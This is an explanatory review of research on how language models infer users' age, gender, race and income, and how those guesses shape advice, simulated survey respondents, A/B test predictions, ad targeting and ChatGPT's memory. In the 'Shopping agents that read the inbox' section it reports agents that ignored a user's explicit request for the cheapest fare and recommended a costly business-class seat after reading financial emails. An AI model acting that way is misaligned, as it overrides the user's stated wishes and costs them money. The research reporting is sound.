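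A simpler explanation is that mentioning expensive things nudges the model towards bigger numbers without any judgement about the user. Asking the same salary question on behalf of a friend would help to separate the two explanations. If mentioning the luxury holiday still raised the model's figure for the friend, its impression of the user probably wasn't the cause.

Telling Llama and Qwen to reflect on possible biases and give fair advice didn't eliminate the differences between groups. The number of significant differences fell from 16 to 9 for political questions, but only from 15 to 14 for benefits, and it stayed at 18 for salaries. The average salary gap went from $334 to $336.

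### One group, several cues

If models inferred a user's group and then adjusted their advice to it, different signs of the same group should change the advice in similar ways. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and GPT-5.2. They signalled that a user was Black or White through a first name, dialect, a real chat history or an explicit label. For each question, they measured how much each cue changed the answer compared with no cue, then correlated these changes across cues.

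Two different cues for the same group had a correlation of only about 0.66, compared with about 0.98 for the same type of cue across Black and White users. So the kind of cue mattered more than the group it pointed to. One reason may be that the added text itself can change an answer. For example, a line of stored memory with a name in it can have an effect whether the name is Tyrone or Greg.

A high correlation doesn't guarantee equal treatment, because a model that took $5,000 off every Black user's salary would still have a correlation of 1. Tonneau and colleagues therefore also compared average outcomes. Names and chat histories mostly produced little or no gap between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced one. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some cues favoured Black users and others favoured White users.

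Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, which covered seven models and included age. They looked for significant differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They found differences in 20 when users stated the attribute in their message, 9 when the models were given real chat histories, and 1 when the system prompt included a name. The 9 differences from chat histories may partly reflect the topics of the conversations, since the researchers used just five per group and didn't control their topics.

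The effect of age on salary advice can depend a lot on the cue. When users stated their age, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher for older users. Weeber and colleagues suggest that the models assumed older people had more experience, although the questions already described the applicant's experience. In Kearney and colleagues' test on real chats, models recommended lower salaries for older users. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, which used the same PRISM chats with other models, found slightly lower salaries for younger users. These results conflict, so it would be premature to say that chatbots favour either the old or the young.

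Stated class can also have exaggerated effects. In *Do Large Language Models Adapt to Language Variation across Socioeconomic Status?*, Bassignana, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5, the first 25 words of posts from lower- and upper-status online communities and asked them to continue. Given only the text, the models used words of similar length for both groups. When the prompt named the writer's status, the models continued lower-status posts with shorter words than the real writers used, and upper-status posts with longer ones. The study tested writing rather than advice, but it suggests that results from prompts that state class may not apply to users whose class a model has to infer.

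### Salaries, symptoms and holiday reading

Most of these studies used small or older models. A 2026 follow-up by the same author to the informal experiment with emojis and luxury words tested advice from models including GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.

In three small open models, steering towards high status raised the recommended salary by 141%. Stronger models still linked names to income when they wrote stories about characters with only a name to go on, giving José about $42,000 and Wei about $111,000. But when users called José, Wei, Emily and Lakisha asked for help with a budget, the models assumed an income of $4,000 a month for all of them.

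The most informative test involved two users who never stated their class. One mentioned Aspen and boarding school, and the other mentioned double shifts and trouble heating an apartment. Both asked the same salary question, and the author then asked the model to estimate their current incomes. Gemini estimated $800,000 to $1 million for the first user and around $85,000 for the second. Its salary advice had been about $147,500 and $145,000, a difference of less than 2%. Claude showed the same pattern. GPT-5.6 refused to give a figure but named Aspen and boarding school as the cues it had noticed.

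So a model can estimate two people's wealth very differently and still give them nearly the same advice. But Gemini was asked for its estimates after it gave the advice, so it might not have made any guess while advising. Either way, the users' apparent wealth barely affected the answer, which is what we should want when the question is about what a job pays.

Medical advice was also consistent. The author described chest symptoms under six names linked to different races and genders, and all 40 answers took the symptoms seriously.

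On matters of taste, however, the models tended to recommend romance and romantic comedies when a book request was cheerful and included a smiling emoji, and more science fiction and thrillers when it was blunt. They described the cheerful user as probably a woman. They also gave travel advice that stressed safety and wellness to users who seemed feminine, and suggested more surfing and nightlife to those who seemed masculine.

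The guess about gender may not have caused any of this. As the author acknowledges, a model might recommend a lighter book in response to a cheerful message, whoever wrote it. A better test would keep the wording the same and change only the gender, or compare cheerful men with cheerful women. The experiment was also small and informal, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast between salaries and novels.

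The author guesses that later training taught the models when they may use what they infer about someone, since using class to set a salary looks like discrimination but using it to pick a holiday looks like personalization. A simpler explanation would also fit the results. A job, a city and a work history give the model most of what it needs to answer a salary question, whereas a request for "a book" contains so little information that the model has to rely on whatever else it can find.

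A user's stated opinions may affect a model's answers in the same way as tastes, and the effect can carry over from one chat to the next. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to give accounts conservative or liberal views on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination. They then opened new chats and asked eight questions on other subjects. The conservative user's answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, while the liberal user's mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often. There was only one invented user on each side, so some of this difference could be chance. A model could also adapt to the four stated opinions without inferring a party.

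The choice of a university or neighbourhood depends on taste, so a model has reason to use what it has inferred, but the choice can also affect someone's income and friends for decades. Kantharuban and colleagues found clear effects in older models' advice on these choices. The informal test of newer models didn't include either one, and both would be good to test next.

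## Simulated survey respondents and customers

A company that wants to know whether people would buy a new shampoo can ask a language model to answer in their place. A real survey takes weeks, while a model can simulate a thousand customers in an afternoon. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) mentions that the start-up Simile recently raised $100 million to build such simulations.

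Building a silicon sample takes three steps:

1. Researchers write a persona for each respondent, or have a model write it.
2. The model reads the persona and a survey question, and answers as that person.
3. The researchers pool the answers.

Pooling usually means taking an average. With *N* personas, the predicted share of people who give answer *r* is

P(*r*) = [P(*r* | persona 1) + … + P(*r* | persona *N*)] / *N*.

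*Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) simulates Moldovan survey responses, for example, by sampling real Moldovans from the World Values Survey, turning their answers into personas, and averaging the model's probabilities over those personas.

### How two guesses can confirm each other

Simulating a customer or survey respondent can involve demographic guessing twice. A shop knows what its customers bought but often not their ages or incomes, so a model may guess these from the purchases. The model then has to answer as, say, a 24-year-old, which means guessing how 24-year-olds behave.

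Suppose 200 of a shop's 1,000 customers buy video games. The model labels those 200 as under 30 and everyone else as older, then answers on each customer's behalf whether they would use a new payment app. Because the model associates apps with young people, it answers yes for 80% of the customers it labeled young and 20% of the others. The shop's managers read that younger customers are four times as likely to use the app.

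In reality, 30% of customers might want the app at every age. The shop never collected anyone's age or opinion of the app, so the finding consists entirely of the model's two assumptions:

P(wants app | buys games) = P(wants app | young) × P(young | buys games) + P(wants app | older) × P(older | buys games).

Every number on the right-hand side came from the model, so simulating 100,000 customers instead of 1,000 would narrow the margin of error but leave the estimate just as wrong.

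*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) describes a similar pipeline, in which a model infers personas from behavioural data and researchers then select those that match a demographic group. But the researchers also compare the pooled answers with those of real people in each group, which a shop can't do if it uses simulation to avoid running a survey.

### Personas that drift as the model writes more

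Even when researchers start from real demographics, the details a model adds can skew the results. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four types of persona, each with more model-written material than the last.

| Persona type | Taken from census data | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Age, sex, race, state | Nothing |
| Objective tabular | The same | Income, education, occupation and similar facts, chosen from fixed lists |
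| Subjective tabular | The same | Also politics, leisure and other personal details, in its own words |
| Descriptive | The same | A free-form description of the person |

The census data had to show how the four attributes combine, because drawing each one separately can produce implausible people, such as someone who earns $500,000 a year but can't afford health insurance.

Li and colleagues drew 1,000 people for each US state and had six open models expand them into about a million personas. They then simulated the 2024 presidential election. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and answered as the voters, the census-only personas came closest to the real result. The more the model had written, the further left the vote moved, and with the descriptive personas the Democrats won every state.

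Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted in the same direction, even though the results were probably in the models' training data. Prompts that asked for neutrality made little difference. The drift also appeared when one model wrote the personas and another answered, so it doesn't come only from using the same model for both steps. Yi-34B, which the researchers tested separately, leaned strongly to the right instead.

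The same thing happened with questions about products and tastes. As the model wrote more, the simulated people increasingly preferred an expensive green car to a cheaper, less green one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no real answers for comparison, so we know the extra text changed the answers but not which version was most accurate. A carmaker that relied on the descriptive personas could still badly overestimate demand for electric cars.

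One explanation may be that the longer personas were more cheerful, often used words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and said little about hardship. The model also had to guess each person's education and job. If it defaulted to the well-educated professional that Amidei and colleagues kept getting, the simulated electorate would lean Democratic even if the model then predicted every vote correctly. Comparing the personas' education and party with real figures for each state would show how much of the drift comes from these guesses.

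Longer personas don't reliably make a model's answers more varied. Yao (2026), in *More Is Not More*, gave seven models 100 open-ended questions and measured how far apart in meaning their opinions were. A single line such as "You are an elementary school teacher" produced most of the gain in variety. Adding a name, age, race, gender and location didn't consistently increase variety further, and it reduced variety in some models. Yao didn't test whether real teachers hold these opinions.

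### When changing the price changes everything else

Companies can test the effect of a change, such as a new price, by showing real shoppers different prices at random and comparing how many buy. *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) found that this design can fail badly with simulated shoppers.

The study used 40 grocery products and set 11 prices for each, from zero to twice the normal price. Given a product and its price, GPT-4o mini played a customer and said whether it would buy the product. The study also included a survey of about 1,000 Americans. Demand among the real people fell as the price rose, but demand among the simulated customers rose at first and then fell, even when free products were excluded.

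To find out why, Gui and Toubia had the model fill in details missing from the prompt. When they raised the price, the model also filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for a competing brand, and a longer shelf life for the product. In the paper's introduction, they say that the customer's demographics can shift too, but in their detailed analysis they name only the product, the shop and the purchase history.

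These assumptions are reasonable in ordinary life, where an expensive cola is often sold in an expensive shop, but an experiment is supposed to change only the price. Gui and Toubia express the difference in the notation Jin and colleagues used to define implicit personalization. The company wants to know P(buy | do(price)), the chance of a sale when it sets the price itself. The model may instead estimate P(buy | price), the chance of a sale in places where the price happens to be that high.

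Suppose someone has a 50% chance of buying a pack of cola when the rival brand costs the same. That chance rises by 10 percentage points for every dollar more the rival costs, and falls by 10 for every dollar less.

| What the simulated shopper assumes | Cola at $6 | Cola at $10 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival costs $8 in both cases | 70% | 30% | −40 points |
| The rival costs $6.50, then $9.50 | 55% | 45% | −10 points |
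| As above, and the $6 cola is about to expire, which lowers its chance by 20 points | 35% | 45% | +10 points |

The shopper follows the same rule about prices throughout. The unstated assumptions alone turn a steep fall in demand into a rise.

Adding detail to the prompt didn't fully solve the problem. Giving the simulated shoppers demographics helped, but the demand curve was still wrong. Gui and Toubia then stated the price of a rival to Coca-Cola, and the simulated shoppers bought Coke only if it cost no more than the rival. Real shoppers often don't check the rival's price, but mentioning it in the prompt made it the deciding factor.

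Adding more facts about the shoppers had a similar effect. With 14 demographic facts, the simulated chance of buying was off by 22.5 percentage points on average. Adding a score for how freely the person spends money cut the error to 9.7 points. Further measures, such as financial literacy and environmental attitudes, mostly raised the error, which ended at 19.3 points with 30 facts.

Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model in the prompt that the price was drawn at random from a stated range and that the customer saw only one price. Researchers normally hide this from human participants, but it gives the model a reason not to infer anything from the price. The error fell in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and just over 60%.

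The remedy probably works, but the comparison has its own confound. The original prompt gave the model the role of a customer, while the revised one gave it the role of an expert in predicting customers, and some of the improvement may come from that change. The error for GPT-4o mini also remained large, falling from 53 points to about 40. Training the model on real survey answers about other products reduced the error to about 13 points, and adding the revised prompt lowered it to 11. The revised prompt is worth using because it costs almost nothing, but training on real data helped far more.

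*Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) repeated the demand task with models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Explaining the experimental design to the models was enough to align their answers with people's. In games where players have to anticipate one another, the models also needed guidance on how to reason.

### Groups with too little variety

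Simulated customers can also be too similar to one another. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared four models from 2023, including GPT-4, with 3,200 people from 16 demographic groups. The questions were open-ended, such as what it is like to be a woman in America today. The researchers also asked people outside a group to answer as if they belonged to it.

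For some groups, the models' answers were closer to outsiders' imitations of the group than to what members wrote about themselves. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it wrote about not being able to see the crowds at the border, though a person with impaired vision is more likely to talk about immigration itself.

The models' answers were also less varied than people's on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 typically covered only three. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, didn't solve this because GPT-4 began to produce gibberish before its answers became as varied as people's.

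Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson blame the way models learn to predict text, which they say rewards the most likely answer. That explanation seems incomplete. Suppose 60% of a group would say yes to a question, and the model gives "yes" a probability of *q*. The usual training penalty is

loss = −0.6 log *q* − 0.4 log(1 − *q*).

The loss is about 0.67 when *q* is 0.6 and about 1.23 when *q* is 0.95. Prediction training therefore favours the true split over the most common answer. Later training on people's preferences is a more likely cause, and the researchers suspect it for the GPT models.

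Giving the model a name such as Darnell Pierre instead of the label "Black man" usually brought its answers closer to those of real group members. Personas based on hobbies, personality types or even star signs worked as well as demographic ones for collecting a wide range of reactions to a product, so a company that only wants varied feedback may not need to guess anyone's demographics.

Flattening could also explain some of the exaggerated group differences that *When Synthetic Users Fail* reports. The share of variation that a group explains is

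share = variation between groups / (variation between groups + variation within groups).

If the variation is 1 between groups and 9 within them, differences between groups account for 10% of the total. If the variation within groups shrinks to 0.5, that share rises to 67%, even though the groups' averages are as far apart as before. Comparing the averages directly would show whether a model exaggerates the gap between groups or only makes people within each group too similar.

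An older experiment shows that stating a person's race and gender can strongly affect their simulated behaviour. Wu and Wang (2024), in *Popular LLMs Amplify Race and Gender Disparities in Human Mobility*, gave models including GPT-4o a first name and asked which of four places the person had most likely visited. Two suggested wealth, such as a resort, and two suggested poverty, such as a soup kitchen. Given only a name, GPT-4o chose a place that suggested wealth 97% of the time. When the prompt also stated race and gender, it did so 95% of the time for white men and 33% of the time for Black men.

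Wu and Wang had no real figures for visits to these places, but they could compare work-related trips with a national travel survey. In the survey, work accounted for 12.8% of white men's trips and 9.4% of white women's, a ratio of about 1.4. GPT-4o chose career-related places for white men about six times as often as for white women. Part of that exaggeration may arise because the model had to choose a single place, as with the tool buyers earlier.

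Such simulated trips could easily mislead a second model. If it guessed people's incomes from the places they visited, it would classify most of the Black men as poor. The two models' outputs would then seem to support each other without any data from a real city.

### Simulated shoppers at Amazon

Online shops regularly run A/B tests, in which some visitors see the current version of a page and others see a new one. In September 2026, Benomar, Perelli and colleagues at Amazon described a system that uses demographic guesses to try to predict the winner without real visitors, in *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation*.

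Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 first read anonymised records of what each customer had done on the site. From these it inferred the customer's age, gender, income, education and household, and then wrote a description of their attitudes to brands, prices and quality. Next, the model played each of 935 customers, looked at images of both versions and rated them from 1 to 10. The system averaged the relative differences in these ratings:

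predicted effect = average of (new version's rating − old version's rating) / old version's rating.

If the result is positive, the system predicts that the new version will win. The researchers checked these predictions against 20 real tests that measured clicks and 20 that measured subscriptions.

| Information given to the model | Clicks, correct winner | Subscriptions, correct winner |
|---|---|---|
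| Full personas | 75% | 80% |
| Full personas from public shopping data | 70% | 90% |
| Inferred demographics only | 65% | 30% |
| One typical shopper | 40% | 60% |
| No persona | 45% | 65% |

The full personas did clearly better than no persona, but 75% is probably optimistic. The researchers started with more than 90 tests and dropped those without a clear real result, which are the hardest to predict. They also compared four ways of asking the question on the same 40 tests and kept the best one. With that format, Sonnet was right 78% of the time overall, while the larger Claude Opus was right only 60%. Each column covers 20 tests, so one test changes a score by 5 points.

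Benomar and colleagues state that the inferred ages, genders and incomes "are not validated against self-reported data". They had chosen one group of customers to represent a broad range of people, but the model placed too many of them between 30 and 40 and very few among the old. They think the model's guesses caused this, not the choice of customers. They could have checked the guesses, because the public shopping data in the table come from a collection that includes the buyers' demographics.

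The 30% score suggests that the guessed demographics are a poor basis for predicting subscriptions, although a coin toss would do that badly about 6% of the time. The useful information may be in the shopping records. The researchers didn't test personas that included shopping behaviour but not demographics, which would show whether the guesses help. If they don't, Amazon could drop them and avoid the stereotypes.

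Errors in the guesses would matter more if someone used the same personas to find out which version older or poorer customers prefer. The 40 tests measured only which version won overall, so they don't show whether the system would predict those groups' preferences correctly.

### When simulated answers match real ones

There is good evidence that silicon samples can reproduce some overall results. Kong and colleagues cite a project in which simulated participants replicated about 75% of 156 psychology and management experiments. Gui and Toubia cite another, covering 70 American studies, in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones but were too large. A company choosing among several messages could reasonably use a model to narrow the list.

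Simulated customers have done well on products too. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated personal care products. The researchers gave the model the real respondents' demographics, so it didn't have to guess them. But the products' average ratings centred on 4.0 out of 5, with a standard deviation of only 0.1, so predicting 4.0 every time would usually be very close. Ranking the products correctly is a harder test.

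The most ambitious approach is to build a digital twin, a simulation of a particular real person. Peng and colleagues describe two encouraging early studies. One based its twins on two-hour interviews with more than 1,000 people, and the other on answers to over 500 questions from *Twin-2K-500*, the dataset mentioned earlier. The twins reached 85% and 88% "relative accuracy", which allows for the fact that people don't always give the same answer twice:

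relative accuracy = twin's accuracy / person's accuracy in matching their own earlier answers.

In the second study, the twins were right 72% of the time, so the people must have matched their own answers about 82% of the time (0.72 / 0.88).

Peng and colleagues then gave that second group of people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. They scored how close each twin's answers were to its human counterpart's as 1 minus the average distance between them, as a share of the scale. They also measured whether the twins differed from one another in the same way as the people did.

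| Information about the person | Closeness | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| None, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Twins built from 500 answers were not measurably closer to the real people than twins built from 14 demographic facts. Their correlation with the real people was higher, so they were somewhat better at predicting who would score higher than whom. Peng and colleagues take the small gain in closeness as a sign that the twins rely on demographic stereotypes. It may also mean that the model's answers rarely differ much from its default, since they were almost as close when it had no information about the person.

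The main results come from GPT-4.1, but newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, didn't do better overall. The twins' answers were less varied than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, so this flattening isn't limited to 2023 models. Peng and colleagues estimate that the twins were about as precise as a survey of ten people for average answers.

In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on more than 70,000 answers from American survey respondents. Giving the models personas built from several real facts about each respondent did not clearly improve their predictions overall and often made them worse. It also moved errors from some groups to others, which an overall average can hide.

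Individual purchases are even harder to predict. In *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) had 40 people shop with Amazon's chatbot Rufus, then gave the same tasks to their digital twins, language-model agents built to imitate them. The twins were good at predicting whether a person would buy something (F1 score of 0.9), but they chose the same product only about 2% of the time.

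The digital twins in Peng and colleagues' study also tended to be more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education. A company that simulates its poorer customers would therefore get less reliable answers than it would for richer ones. It would do better to survey some of those customers, asking directly for their age and income. Even a few hundred responses would let the company check both the model's demographic guesses and the behaviour the model predicts from them.

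## Advertising, recommendations and stored profiles of real customers

A company can sort its customers into groups such as "high-income" without surveying them, and treat each group differently. Marketers call this segmentation. A program or a language model labels each customer based on data such as purchases or chat history, and the company uses the label to choose which advertisement, product or price the customer sees.

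### What a wrong label costs

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of a shop's 1,000 customers have high incomes. The shop labels customers "high-income" if they show a cue such as buying expensive coffee. 60% of the customers with high incomes show the cue, and so do 25% of the rest.

| | Labelled high-income | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income | 180 | 120 | 300 |
| Lower income | 175 | 525 | 700 |
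| Total | 355 | 645 | 1,000 |

Only 180 of the 355 labelled customers (51%) really have high incomes. That is still better than picking customers at random, which would be right 30% of the time.

Whether the label is worth using depends on what the shop does with it. Suppose a luxury catalogue costs $2 to send, and each sale from it brings in $50. If one in ten high-income customers buys something and one in a hundred of the others does, a catalogue brings in $5 on average from a high-income customer and 50 cents from anyone else.

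| Who gets the catalogue | Number sent | Profit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | −$150.00 |
| Labelled customers | 355 | $277.50 |
| All high-income customers, if the shop could identify them | 300 | $900.00 |

So a label that is wrong about half the time can turn a loss into a profit. The mistakes still cost the shop $622.50 compared with labelling everyone correctly. It wastes $262.50 on the 175 people it wrongly labelled as high-income, and gives up $360 by missing 120 customers who do have high incomes.

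A more accurate label can be less profitable. If the shop also required a second, independent cue with the same rates, it would apply the label to 108 high-income customers and about 44 others. The label would be right 71% of the time, but profit would fall to about $258 because the shop would miss 192 high-income customers instead of 120.

The shop may never notice which customers it has left out. It sends the catalogue only to labelled customers, so all of its roughly 20 sales come from them, and the label seems to predict buyers better than it does. If the shop also sent the catalogue to a random sample of the other customers, it would find that they buy about half as often as the labelled ones.

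Labelling errors affect customers too. An unwanted catalogue is a small nuisance, but the shop might use the same label to decide who gets a discount. If it sent vouchers only to unlabelled customers, 175 people with lower incomes would miss out and 120 people with high incomes would receive them.

### Luxury gifts for rich countries

Language models can match products to people's incomes even when no shop has told them to. In 2024, before shopping agents were common, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim asked four models to help choose gifts for two friends, one in a rich country and one in a poor country (*Global is Good, Local is Bad?*). The models had to suggest a luxury or non-luxury brand for each friend, and the prompt allowed them to choose the same type for both. The table shows how often they chose luxury brands.

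| Model | Friend in a rich country | Friend in a poor country |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.9% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 98.5% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 7B | 100% | 16.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 88.2% | 11.8% |

The user was paying for both gifts, so the friends' incomes were no reason to spend less on one of them. A country's average income is also weak evidence about a particular person who lives there.

The design probably exaggerates the effect, though, because the prompt put a rich country next to a poor one and offered two kinds of brand, which encourages the model to pair them up. Asking about one friend at a time would be a fairer test. The prompt also stated the country, so the study doesn't show how a model would use a guess based on someone's habits.

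### Shopping agents that read the inbox

The more recent *Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) does test such guesses, using AI agents, which are models that can use tools and act on a user's behalf. The agents recommended flights, health insurance and graduate programmes from fixed lists of 200 options each.

The researchers invented 32 users, all called Alex. Each was at one of two extremes on five attributes: finances, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. The users made the same request, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agents could look up their attributes in a profile or read their emails. The researchers then calculated

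gap = average price recommended to wealthy users − average price recommended to poor users.

Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthy users. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gaps, at $198 for flights and $284 a month for insurance.

Priyanshu and colleagues also compared these recommendations with what the agents suggested when they knew nothing about the user. On average, the agents recommended flights that cost $85 more than this baseline to wealthy users and $51 less to poor users. The researchers describe the pattern as upselling, but it may also have been good service, since some wealthy travellers would want business class and most people short of money would welcome a cheaper flight. They accept that a gap alone doesn't show that anyone is worse off.

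An agent that ignores a request to save money is much harder to defend. Priyanshu and colleagues report that some agents still considered the user's wealth when explicitly asked for the cheapest option. In one example, the user asked for the most affordable fare to Chicago. Without personal information, the agent found a $91 economy ticket. After reading three emails about the user's finances, it recommended a $601 business-class seat, although the $91 ticket was still available.

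The profiles described the user's finances directly, so the emails are a better test of inference. When Gemini 2.5 Flash could open only two emails, its gap for flights was $175, compared with $91 when it could read the whole inbox. It nearly always opened the two financial emails first, so the rest of the inbox may have weakened their effect.

Hiding some of the information didn't necessarily help. The table shows how hiding the user's employment affected the monthly insurance gap.

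| Model | Full profile | Employment hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $284 | $317 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $217 | $246 |
| GPT-5.5 | $122 | $171 |

The models seem to have relied more on the financial information that remained. Hiding that information worked far better, cutting gaps in flight prices from between $92 and $198 to between −$1 and $17. A user who wants to limit this behaviour could therefore start by keeping an agent away from bank emails.

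The invented users were either rich or in financial trouble, so the gaps would probably be smaller for most real people. The experiment also involved no real purchases. Still, the result contrasts with the informal test in which users' apparent wealth barely changed newer models' salary advice. The difference could be because wealth affects which flight someone might want, but that doesn't explain the gaps when the user has asked for the cheapest flight.

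### Prices and advertising copy

The agents in that experiment changed which options they recommended, but every user faced the same price list. A seller's model could instead offer each customer a different price. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026) comes close to testing this by having AI merchants choose a product version and price for each customer. But the merchants learn only from which offers customers accepted before, and the researchers deliberately left out customers' identities, so the results can't show whether a model would charge more to someone it took to be rich.

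Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large to write messages about energy and climate for men or women in four age groups. Messages for men and younger people tended to be more assertive, while those for women and older people tended to emphasize warmth and care more. Adding a theme and a region to the prompt widened these differences.

Islam measured assertiveness with a score for each message:

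score = (*H* − *L*) / (*H* + *L*) + (*C* − *D*) / (*C* + *D*) + 0.1 × *I*

*H* and *L* count verbs that suggest high and low agency, *C* counts words of certainty such as "must", *D* counts hedges such as "might", and *I* counts commands. A message with three high-agency verbs, one low-agency verb, two words of certainty, two hedges and three commands would score 0.5 + 0 + 0.3 = 0.8. This score, which Islam calls a persuasion score, measures wording, and a gentle message may well persuade more people than a forceful one. The prompts stated the reader's age and gender, so the models didn't have to infer them.

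Other prompts call for stereotypes more openly. *Gender and Race Bias in Consumer Product Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026) gives GPT-4o a race or gender and asks for ten products, with reasons why people in that group would need each one. A model can hardly follow that instruction without generalising about the group.

Sellers may not need to guess a customer's age to write a good advertisement. In *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025), people chose between AI-written and human-written advertisements that used general persuasion principles, such as an appeal to authority. They preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time, with little difference by age or gender. People who prefer an advertisement may still not buy the product.

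None of these studies measured real sales. There seems to be no published field evidence that a language model's guesses about customers' ages or incomes increase a seller's profit, or that they make poorer customers pay more.

### What ChatGPT remembers

A chatbot can also build up a profile of its user over time. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the ACM Web Conference, examined what ChatGPT's memory feature had stored about 80 users. The users had requested their data under European data protection law, which gives people the right to a copy of the data a company holds about them, and donated it to the researchers.

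Users had asked for only 84 of the 2,050 memories in the data, or 4%, judging by phrases such as "remember" or "note that" in their messages. ChatGPT had created the other 96% unprompted. The automatic share was similar in larger collections. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) found that it was 95% of 7,051 memory updates, and Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* put it at 99.4% of 12,112 memories.

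Dash and colleagues found psychological content in 52% of the memories. Nearly three-quarters of these memories recorded desires, a category that includes ordinary preferences and goals, so the content was often less intimate than it sounds. But some memories were very personal, including one about a user's fear of failure in career decisions and another about a user's loneliness.

The researchers had GPT-4o judge how well each memory followed from what the user had written.

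| GPT-4o's judgement | Share of memories |
|---|---|
| Stated or paraphrased | 77% |
| Logically inferred | 14% |
| Weakly supported | 5% |
| Unsupported | 4% |

When one user asked for bands like Nirvana, ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." GPT-4o rated this memory weakly supported, although it is probably true. Some memories that looked unsupported may have come from uploaded files that GPT-4o had no access to, so the combined 9% for the last two rows may be too high. That 9% is far below the rate of unsupported claims in MirageBench, roughly 40%, but the tasks there encouraged models to embellish.

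Dash and colleagues also describe 84% of the memories as directly grounded in what users wrote. This figure is less convincing because it comes from checking how many of a memory's words appear anywhere in the user's history. A long history contains most common words, so a false memory could pass this check.

A stored profile can make income easier to guess even if every entry is true. With someone's job and debts in the profile, a model can estimate their income with little reliance on cues such as their phone. Garimella found occupations or employers in 700 memories. Of the 577 users with at least three memories, 17 had eight or more demographic attributes recorded. One memory described missed mortgage payments and the threat of losing a home. Garimella used GPT-5 to label the data and presents the analysis as a first pass.

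To keep such details out of memory, Dash and colleagues trained models to reword users' questions. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" became "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" More than 94% of the reworded questions no longer tied the sensitive information to the user. But without that information, a chatbot can't tailor its advice to the user's circumstances.

The memory system has changed since these users donated their data. The new version began rolling out on 4 June 2026, according to the technology news site Thurrott. OpenAI's *Dreaming* explains that a background process now combines information from many conversations, and that users can read and correct a summary of the result. The process also updates old entries, for example by changing a planned trip to Singapore to a past one. This should help with outdated memories, which models in the MirageBench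 pilot failed to remove.

The older percentages therefore don't describe the current system, which normally creates memories automatically. OpenAI evaluates the new memory on whether it carries facts forward, follows preferences and stays current. A system could do well on all three and still store unsupported guesses, so someone should repeat the ChatGPT study on the new version.

### Whether memory feeds advertising

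Garimella asked whether memory might eventually serve advertisers. In ChatGPT, it already can if the user's settings allow it. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that the company began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for users of the free plan and the low-cost Go plan. The system chooses ads using the current conversation and advertisers' targeting choices. If users have turned on both personalised ads and memory, it can also use ChatGPT's memories of them and their past chats.

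OpenAI says advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks, and never see anyone's chats or memories. It also says ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers and don't appear near conversations about health or politics. Users can turn off personalisation, which wasn't initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

These rules keep users' profiles from advertisers, but they don't prevent OpenAI's own system from inferring who might buy something. OpenAI doesn't list estimated income among the signals it uses, but a memory about overtime shifts or a new nanny could carry similar information. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* adds that the user's device can affect the choice of ad. In the American shopping surveys, owning an iPhone was one of the best single clues to income.

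Outside researchers could set up accounts that differ in one stored memory, ask the same questions from each, and compare the ads. Without such a test, we don't know whether people who seem poor see different ads from people who seem rich.

### Adults whom ChatGPT takes for teenagers

In January 2026, OpenAI announced a system that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. It uses the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how their usage changes over time. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics a person discusses as a signal. The prediction can override the date of birth the user gave.

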